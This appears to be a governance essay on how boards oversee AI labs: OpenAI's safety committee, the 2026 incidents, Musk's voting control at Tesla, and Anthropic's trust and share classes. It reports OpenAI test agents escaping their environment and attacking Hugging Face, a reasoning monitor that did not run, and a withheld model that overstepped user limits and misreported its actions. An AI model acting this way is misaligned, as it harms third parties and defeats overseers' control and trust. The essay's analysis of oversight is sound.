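The California memorandum gives Kolter better access to information than most outside directors have. He sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the same safety information as the company's directors. But if executives don't tell the company's board about an incident, Kolter has no automatic way to learn of it.

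The committee could also ask for staff. The company must by contract provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two sides disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee's members are part-time directors and, as far as outsiders can tell, have made little use of this right. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit works full-time on overseeing the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to give away money.

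Kolter testified at the Musk trial in the spring of 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He said it had met no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the release veto works, and it partly answers Weissman, although it is unclear from the testimony which models the committee wanted delayed, or why. The lack of pushback may mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused them little difficulty.

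### The warnings before July

The table lists the main decisions of 2026, based on Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and Not For Private Gain.

| Date | Event | Who decided | Committee's publicly known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents under test reach the internet and an internal team notices | Nobody named; testing continues | None |
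| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation | OpenAI's responders, who advise that stopping it "was not required" | None |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume after agents crash an internal server | The company | None |
| July | About 700 agents take part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face | Nobody ordered it | Oversight of the later investigation |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards and slower training | The company | None |
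| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | The company | None |
| Late September | OpenAI halts training of some of its most advanced models | The company | None |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | None |

"None" in the last column means that nobody has publicly described a role for the committee. The committee may have heard about several of these events, or even asked for some of the pauses. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, says only that it does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents.

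OpenAI wrote in its August report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Missing a warning sign and failing to act on one call for different remedies.

OpenAI seems to have missed what happened on 13 May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts that day and used them to probe the site. He thinks catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about his findings, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. A reporting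 line to the board would not have helped here, because executives cannot report an event that nobody has detected.

The advice of 27 June is more worrying for a board. By then, staff had connected the suspicious activity with the evaluation causing it, and they chose to let the evaluation run. They may have had sensible reasons. A test of hacking skill is bound to produce odd behaviour, and one employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People who have seen many harmless incidents naturally expect the next one to be harmless.

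Stopping one evaluation does little harm, so even a small chance of a serious loss can justify it. As a rough rule, a halt is worthwhile when the probability of the loss times its size (pL) is greater than the harm from the delay (c). If a week's delay does a thousandth of the harm of a major breach, any chance of a breach above 0.1% justifies the halt. The responders did not need the committee's permission to stop, but the committee's main power was to veto releases, so it had no obvious occasion to ask why they hadn't. A simple rule could have changed this, such as requiring staff to tell Kolter within a day whenever an agent gets out of its test environment.

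### Two employees write to executives

On 29 September *The New York Times* gave details of the employee warnings that executives had reportedly dismissed. Two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, saying that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article.

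They seem to have been right about the monitoring. OpenAI has since acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, did not run on those evaluations. This does not prove that the executives acted recklessly, since someone at a company like OpenAI probably wants more monitoring for every test, and most tests do not lead to an attack on another company. But the executives responsible for the release schedule were also deciding whether a complaint about it went any further.

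Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, concluded that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it did nothing. There is less evidence against the directors than against the executives, because the emails went to executives and nobody has reported that a director saw them. OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline in 2024 for cases much like this one. It is not publicly known whether the two employees used it or knew that they could.

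### Weaker rules and departing staff

The committee also depends on the rules for when staff must stop. OpenAI's main rulebook is the Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by how much damage they could help cause. It covers models OpenAI uses internally and commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the first. The new framework mostly covers models deployed outside the company and omits the earlier commitment to stop development. It also says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside testers, whereas the older framework has the company work with them.

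SB 53's penalties apply to the document that omits the commitment, while the commitment itself remains voluntary, which is awkward for anyone who wants to stop a training run. OpenAI can fairly answer that it never withdrew the older framework, and that a company will write a document narrowly if it faces penalties for breaking it. But as of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised the older framework since April 2025, so an engineer who checked it to see who could order a halt would have found an outdated corporate structure and no mention of the committee's power to halt a release.

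The staff who applied these rules were also changing. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, and Not For Private Gain reports significant turnover among the safety staff. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee was consulted about the new framework or the departures. A committee without its own staff relies heavily on the company's safety team, so it has good reason to ask why members of that team leave.

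### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI first paused training when its next model, Astra, approached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, its September 2026 update, that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August, then classed Astra as critical and released it in September.

In one sense the framework worked, since it called for a halt at the critical level and OpenAI did slow down. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to write safeguards for critical models before it had such a model, and was now improvising them. Both points seem right, and the improvisation made the committee's judgement more important. Without a written standard for what is safe enough, somebody has to decide, and OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

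The restart is probably the best available test of whether the committee's approval right covers training as well as releases. If it does, the company needed the committee's consent to resume its largest run ten days after announcing new safeguards, and it could easily say it got that consent. If nobody asked the committee, the right in practice covers only releases.

In late September OpenAI halted training again, this time of some of its most advanced models, and the company again made the public announcement. It had just disclosed that its models had visited the websites of two US government agencies and read public information there. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards in place.

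On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users set and for telling them accurately what it had done. OpenAI had found these problems in its own tests.

Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as outside, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A stricter standard for release makes sense when the main danger is misuse by customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for OpenAI, with no customers involved. A model that oversteps its instructions too often to be sold could do the same kind of damage during a test. The announcement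 concerned only the model's release.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he listed slower development as one way a company could respond.

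A director who believes this is unlikely to approve a release just because the paperwork is complete. Christiano can also judge technical evidence for himself. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the risks. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far outsiders can verify very little of the committee's own behaviour.

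His appointment may also help separate the nonprofit's board from the company's. When OpenAI restructured, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports the state's condition that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, must serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano would satisfy this if he stays off the company's board. California's version requires a "current" director, which, read literally, means someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025.

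Neither state's condition protects the committee's members from removal by their colleagues on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and Delaware before it makes significant changes in governance, but replacing one stubborn member might not count as either.

### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July attack. Forlini (2026) explains in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. METR studies how people might lose control of AI.

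A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the committee and two other safety bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company objected to her opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she said, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni said a manager accused him of talking too much to outside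 safety organisations.

Balesni's case involves the board most directly. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the three researchers claim in their letter that he did so "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* applies this claim to all three, but they made it only about Balesni's work. Korbak's defence was that he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation.

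OpenAI replied that "a thorough investigation" had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the same memo, the research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

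OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right, though it may have good reasons to keep personnel files private. The answer depends largely on what OpenAI's policies were in July and August, when it was dealing with an unprecedented investigation. A dated copy of those policies would show whether they were as clear as OpenAI maintains.

The directors are in a much better position to find out, because any of them who discussed Balesni's outside contacts with him knows it. If directors encouraged the contacts and executives then dismissed him for them, other staff will learn that a director's support offers little protection. If he told the directors only in general terms, OpenAI's case is stronger. The committee could review the file in confidence and publish a short finding, so that private details stay protected and the remaining staff know where they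 stand. So far the company has replied publicly, but the committee has not.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors can give directors information that depends less on the executives' goodwill. OpenAI tried this on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. The researchers found several weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had fixed, but they did not check the fixes. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact.

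The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also brief. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers spent six days on site and had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Even so, much of what the public knows about the scale of the attack comes from their report.

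On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and unfinished models. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

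Apollo's terms are the best known. It will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. thezvi quotes the conditions on their contents in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

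These conditions are fairly good for publishing findings but much more restrictive about talking to staff. OpenAI chooses the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee cannot complain to them about management in confidence. Transluce can likewise speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

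A list of approved names can leave out everyone who knows of a serious problem. Suppose 50 people work on a model and three of them know of such a problem. If OpenAI approves ten of the 50 at random, there is about a 50% chance that the list includes none of the three. If managers leave out people they consider difficult, that chance rises, even if nobody means to conceal anything.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The company also has secrets to protect, and a researcher who works inside OpenAI one year may advise its rivals the next. All of this supports limits on what assessors can take away or publish, but it is a weaker argument for telling the company which employees approached the assessors.

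The reported terms don't give the assessors a way to contact the committee directly. Its members can read the published reports, but a report that appears after four months may come too late for them to stop a training run. Kolter could ask each assessor for a private monthly briefing, with employees' names removed. The briefings would barely reduce OpenAI's secrecy, because directors are already entitled to the company's information.

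### Was the committee bypassed?

The case that executives bypassed the committee rests mainly on events from May to July. Staff saw the agents misbehaving, responders decided not to stop the evaluation, and executives reportedly put the release schedule ahead of two employees' concerns. Nothing public suggests that any of these decisions went to the directors. The dismissals then removed two people who had investigated the result.

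"Bypassed" may still be the wrong word, because it implies that somebody should have asked the committee and chose not to. That would clearly be true if OpenAI had released a model without the committee's review. But the July attack came from a test of an unreleased model, and no published rule required anyone to consult the committee about such a test. This explanation puts less blame on the executives, but it is no more reassuring, because the same thing could happen again without anyone breaking a rule.

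OpenAI's defenders can cite the pauses. The company stopped valuable training runs, gave up a release on the eve of its conference and let outsiders examine its systems, all without being ordered to by a regulator. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the model reached the public. The August pauses are weaker evidence because they followed an attack that Hugging Face had made public, and most companies would slow down after that, whatever powers their committees had.

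The pauses were real restraint, but by every public account the executives chose them. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies here. A company whose executives want to pause will pause whether its board is strong or weak, so the pauses are little evidence of what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a run and Altman did not. Kolter's two delays are closer to a test of that, but they applied to releases rather than runs, and nobody resisted them.

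The committee may have done more than the record shows. Kolter described questions that delayed models without a formal order, and that kind of influence is seldom recorded. Its members might have pressed for the pauses in private and let the executives take the credit, which would be a sensible way to work with a chief executive. On the public evidence, though, OpenAI's executives more likely decided when to stop and restart, with the committee in a supporting role that outsiders cannot measure.

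A California lawsuit may produce more evidence. On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed with its assessors, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

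According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The suit names both the company and its nonprofit as defendants (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Musk's lawsuit led to Kolter's testimony about the two delays, and Bonta's could force OpenAI to disclose how many of the testing incidents the committee heard about, and when.

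## Tesla's board and an executive who could take AI work elsewhere

OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave in November 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, had a stronger position because he already owned an AI company that could take the work. Tesla develops self-driving software and humanoid robots, and its directors have had to decide how many voting shares to pay Musk to keep that work inside the company. The case concerns control of an AI project, not a proven safety failure.

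### A demand for a quarter of the votes

On 15 January 2024, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics "without having ~25% voting control". Without that control, he would "prefer to build products outside of Tesla", Fortune (2024) reports. He held roughly half that share at the time because he had sold a lot of stock, partly to buy Twitter (now X) in 2022.

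Musk said he wanted to be influential but not impossible to overrule. With 25% of the voting power, he said, he could still be overridden if twice as many shareholders voted against him as with him (Jobs & Hire, *Elon Musk Pushing AI Advancements, Seeks 25% Voting Power*, 2024). He thought 15% or less would make a takeover too easy. In July 2025 he told investors that he feared activist shareholders would oust him, but accepted that the board must be able to fire him if he goes "crazy" (Fortune, 2025).

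Most executives who threaten to leave would first have to find money and staff, and would lose their current job. Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI (Erskine, *Musk reportedly shifted AI chip shipments from Tesla to xAI*). He could send new AI work there and remain Tesla's chief executive.

Governance experts said the threat might conflict with his duties to Tesla (BusinessLIVE, 2024). Directors and officers generally may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company. Tesla's board could have insisted on this duty, but it is hard to say which AI products belong to a carmaker. A chatbot has little to do with cars, but a company can use the same engineers and processors to build chatbots or driving software.

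### Processors and engineers

A conflict over processors had started the month before Musk's post. Electrek (2024) quotes an internal Nvidia memo from December 2023, which describes Musk as "prioritizing X H100 GPU cluster deployment at X versus Tesla". Nvidia had reserved 12,000 H100 processors, which companies use to train AI models, for Tesla, but was to send them to X instead. Tesla would get the processors that X had ordered for January and June. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*, CNBC revealed the memo in June 2024 and reported that the swap had delayed the delivery of more than $500 million of processors to Tesla by months. Other Nvidia emails connected Musk's efforts to obtain processors with xAI.

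Musk replied that Tesla "had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on" and that they would have sat in a warehouse. He said an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was nearly ready and would house 50,000 H100s (Data Center Dynamics). If the factory had no room, the swap may have done Tesla little harm. Directors could have checked his claim against the building schedule and the power supply.

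Even if the swap did no harm, it matters who approved it. Musk ran both Tesla, which gave up its place in the queue, and X, which took it. When processors are scarce, an earlier delivery date is worth money, and an independent Tesla director could have asked X to pay for it. Press accounts of the swap mention no approval by Tesla's board.

That June, a Cleveland pension fund and two other shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They alleged that he had founded a competitor, xAI, and diverted talent and resources to it, and that the board had let him. They wanted him to hand his stake in xAI to Tesla. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the board about what she called a misappropriation of company resources (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). Neither the complaint nor the letter establishes that Musk broke the law.

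Testimony from an earlier lawsuit over Musk's pay suggests that the directors did not supervise such transfers closely. The trial judge's opinion, *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024), describes Musk asking roughly 50 Tesla engineers to "volunteer" to help him assess Twitter's engineers. No director objected. Director James Murdoch testified that the audit committee was monitoring the work and that Tesla was being paid for it, but he could not estimate how many engineers had gone. Nobody at Tesla could read Musk's company email without his permission unless the law required it, so directors would have struggled to discover a transfer he had arranged himself.

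### Paying someone who planned to stay

The pay lawsuit concerned stock options that Tesla's board offered Musk in January 2018. They covered shares equal to 12% of the company, in 12 tranches. Each tranche required Tesla's market value to rise by $50 billion, up to $650 billion for the last, and the company to meet a revenue or profit target. The award was worth up to $55.8 billion. In March 2018, shareholders approved it with 73% of the votes cast, not counting those of Musk and his brother Kimbal, who was also a director.

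McCormick found that Musk had controlled the negotiations. One director, Antonio Gracias, had more than $1 billion invested in Musk's companies and regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, had known Musk for 15 years and had at least $75 million in his other companies. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, was Musk's former divorce lawyer. Kimbal Musk, Gracias and Murdoch all lacked independence, and with Musk they made up half of the eight active directors.

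Some directors without such ties also had a lot to lose. Robyn Denholm, who later became chair, called her pay as a director "life-changing". *It's Not DE, It's You* (Petty, Albano and McKissick, 2024) reports that in a separate case, Tesla's directors agreed to a $735 million settlement over their own pay. Such high pay gives a director a reason to avoid a fight with the chief executive.

McCormick's most damaging criticism was that the directors never asked whether they needed the award to keep Musk. He had made clear from the start that he did not intend to leave. He already owned 21.9% of Tesla, so every $50 billion added to its value made him more than $10 billion richer. Despite its very high price, the award did not commit him in writing to spend a set amount of time at Tesla.

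### The award is cancelled and restored

McCormick cancelled the award on 30 January 2024, two weeks after Musk's demand for 25%. Musk responded by calling for Tesla to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas. A special committee, which had only one director by the end, recommended both the move and a second vote on his pay. In June 2024, most of the disinterested shares voting supported the award again. Tesla had sent shareholders the full judgment and warned them that a replacement package might lead to an accounting charge of more than $25 billion.

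McCormick refused to change her decision, ruling that a company could not reverse the result with a vote held after the trial. Tesla and the directors appealed. In August 2025, while the appeal was pending, the board gave Musk an interim award, which O'Kane (2025) values at $29 billion in *Elon Musk’s $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court*.

The board then offered Musk a much larger package of 423,743,904 shares, again in 12 tranches. It could be worth about $1 trillion if he meets every target. Tesla's market value must reach $2 trillion for the first tranche and $8.5 trillion for the last. Each tranche also requires meeting an operating target, such as delivering a million robots. Shareholders approved the package in November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes. A year later Musk had earned none of the tranches, according to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon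 Musk’s CEO role*.

On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 award in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). A court can cancel a deal only if it can put both sides back where they started, and the justices held that no court could return six years of Musk's work. They awarded $1 in nominal damages to the shareholder who sued. They had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties and did not decide the question, so they neither confirmed nor overturned McCormick's findings about the directors' independence.

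Musk gave up the interim award in April 2026 but kept the 2018 award and the chance to earn the 2025 package. His bargaining position had changed a good deal between 2018 and 2025. In 2018 he had said he would stay, but by 2025 he had said he might build AI elsewhere and had a company ready to do it. McCormick's objection that retention pay was unnecessary is therefore much weaker against the 2025 package.

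### How the shares become votes

Paying Musk in shares also makes him harder to outvote. If he holds a fraction s of the votes and everyone votes, his opponents need more than 0.5/(1 − s) of the other votes to defeat him. The table applies this formula to his stake at different times.

| Situation | Musk's stake | Other votes needed to defeat him |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2018 award | 21.9% | 64% |
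| Most he could reach under the 2018 award | 28.3% | 70% |
| July 2025 | 13% | 57% |
| His demand | 25% | 67% |
| Late 2026 | 19.8% | 62% |
| After earning the whole 2025 package | About 28% | 69% |

The stake for late 2026 is Tesla's count of what Musk beneficially owns, which can include options that carry no votes until he exercises them. The last row is an estimate. The 2018 award covered about 304 million shares and diluted other shareholders by about 8%, which implies a total of roughly 3.8 billion shares. Each tranche of the 2025 package would add a little under 1% to that total. Musk would pass 25% with the eighth tranche if he sold no shares before then. Until he earns a tranche, Tesla's corporate secretary votes those shares in the same proportions as everyone else's, so they give him no extra influence.

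Musk's advantage was larger than these figures show, because many shareholders never vote. Allowing for this, McCormick calculated that opponents would have needed about 71% of the other shares to defeat him in 2018. Some changes to Tesla's bylaws also required a supermajority. With turnout at 80%, he could have blocked such changes with the support of fewer than one in ten of the other shares.

### Why directors pay for a project to continue

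McCormick borrows the term "Superstar CEO" from legal scholars, who use it for a chief executive whom directors and investors believe to be uniquely valuable. Directors who believe this, rightly or wrongly, hesitate to question the executive because they fear that even annoying him could harm the company.

If ordering a halt might also drive the executive away, the rough rule for a halt, pL > c, becomes pL > c + qV, where q is the chance that he leaves because of the order and V is the value the company would lose if he left.

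Suppose a halt would do $1 billion of harm and might avert a $100 billion loss. Without the executive's threat, the directors should order it if the chance of averting the loss is above 1%. Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger* values Tesla at $1.7 trillion. Suppose the order has a 10% chance of making him leave, and his departure would wipe out a fifth of that value. This adds $34 billion to the expected cost of the halt, so the chance of averting the loss must exceed 35%. Directors can reason this way without being corrupt or careless. On the same figures, they could justify paying him up to $34 billion to remove the risk of his leaving.

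Shares also give the executive a reason to keep the work inside the company. If he owns 13% of a public company and half of a private one, he gains by moving a project to the private company as long as it keeps more than 26% of its value. If the board raises his stake in the public company to 28%, the project has to keep more than 56%. The larger stake makes moving a project less attractive, but he would still profit from moving one that keeps most of its value.

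A board could seek the same result without giving up votes by paying in cash or non-voting shares and requiring the executive to offer new AI projects to the company first. But Musk said his demand was "primarily about ensuring the right amount of voting influence", so money alone would probably not have satisfied him. The payment he wanted would make later directors less able to stop him.

### The board's defence

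Tesla's directors described the 2018 award as "6% for $600 billion of growth". Musk would raise his stake by about six percentage points only if the company's value grew by roughly $600 billion under him, which it did. The Delaware Supreme Court noted that nobody disputed that he had fully performed his side of the deal or that shareholders had benefited.

Musk also answered the argument that his existing shares were enough motivation. He said that Fidelity and other investors owned similar stakes, and asked, "Why don't they show up for work?" (MotorBiscuit). That is a fair point, since owning shares does not oblige anyone to work. But McCormick found that the directors had not tried to prove that the award caused Tesla's growth, and Musk might have worked just as hard for much less.

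The shareholders' approval is the directors' best argument. In 2018, investors did not know that Tesla's internal projections showed it meeting eleven of the operating targets by 2020, and Tesla had wrongly told them that key directors were independent. By June 2024, they could read about both problems at length in McCormick's judgment. She thought parts of the new proxy statement were misleading too, but shareholders who voted yes almost certainly knew about the directors' ties to Musk.

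Those investors may have been right that keeping Musk was worth the price. But they voted after he said he might take AI work elsewhere, and rejecting his pay could have cost them money. The votes are good evidence that shareholders wanted him to stay, but they do not show that the directors could have refused him. They also would not settle whether a board should halt a dangerous AI project, because much of the harm could fall on people who own no Tesla shares.

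### From xAI to SpaceX

By 2026 Tesla's directors could order a halt to the company's own work on cars and robots, but not to the training of a model at xAI. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had merged with xAI four months before going public in June. The merger valued the two companies at $1.25 trillion. Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI became SpaceX stock, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*. Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX.

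In October 2026 Musk announced that Tesla and SpaceX had formed special committees to consider merging. He has stayed out of the talks because of his conflict of interest, but SpaceX says any deal needs his approval, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). Holders of half of Tesla's outstanding shares would also have to agree. Ehrenpreis, who still chairs Tesla's compensation committee, joined SpaceX's board in February, and both companies list him as independent.

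At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Denholm, who leads its special committee, said the two sides had not reached an agreement. Shareholders re-elected her and Musk. The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* reports that CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, voted against both, citing a lack of independence from the chief executive. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported both but opposed the executives' pay.

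A merger would largely end the conflict over processors, because the same shareholders would own both AI operations. It would also give Musk more control than he has at Tesla now, and he might not have to meet any of the 2025 targets to get it. If the committee rejects the merger, Musk will still be Tesla's chief executive and can still send his next AI project to a company where he has most of the votes.

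## Anthropic's trust and its founders' voting share

Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes by himself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 under an arrangement in which seven founders together control most of the ordinary votes and a separate trust chooses most of the directors. Nobody knows how well this would work in a crisis, because Anthropic's board and executives have never had a public conflict. Outsiders can judge it only by its written rules and by what happened to boards elsewhere.

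### Five kinds of share

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The company is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while letting it earn profits for investors. It therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

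Anthropic's first prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the same five and offers the public 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
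| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust does not choose. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the new Class F share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Until then the founders had no extra voting power.

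### Counting the votes

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests, and the founders vote the Class F share against it. Even if every Class A share supports the proposal, it loses by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more shares would not change the result, because the Class F share always keeps 50.1% of the vote.

The real margin would be wider because the founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote however they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. According to Astera's Russian report *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, the seven founders would own about 22% of Class A after the share sale. That would give them another 11% of the general votes (0.22 × 49.9). If they voted together and every other shareholder opposed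 them, they would win by about 61% to 39%. Buyers of the 825 million new shares would have between 5% and 6% of the votes.

Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to cast the whole 50.1%. Dario Amodei therefore cannot control the share alone, and he and his sister would need two more founders. If there is no majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If one founder abstained and the others tied three to three, the Class A holders would in effect decide.

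As founders leave, fewer people control the share. With five founders left, three could direct it, and with three left, two could outvote every public shareholder. Founder control starts to end only after there have been fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a short account of the final prospectus, adds that the company must then wait another 450 days before it takes back the share without paying for it. By that account, founder control could last about a year and a half after the number of founders falls below three.

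The trust keeps its Class T share after founder control ends, and Class A holders then decide the general votes. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic would also divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders cannot easily remove directors with staggered terms, so a board that ordered an unpopular halt would keep some protection from investors after founder control ended.

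### What the trust can do against the founders

The founders' votes cannot remove the Class T directors, whom the trust elects and who make up a majority of the board. A majority of the board can dismiss Amodei or order a halt, but the trust itself can only choose and advise the directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees think a model is dangerous and the directors disagree, the trustees have to choose other directors.

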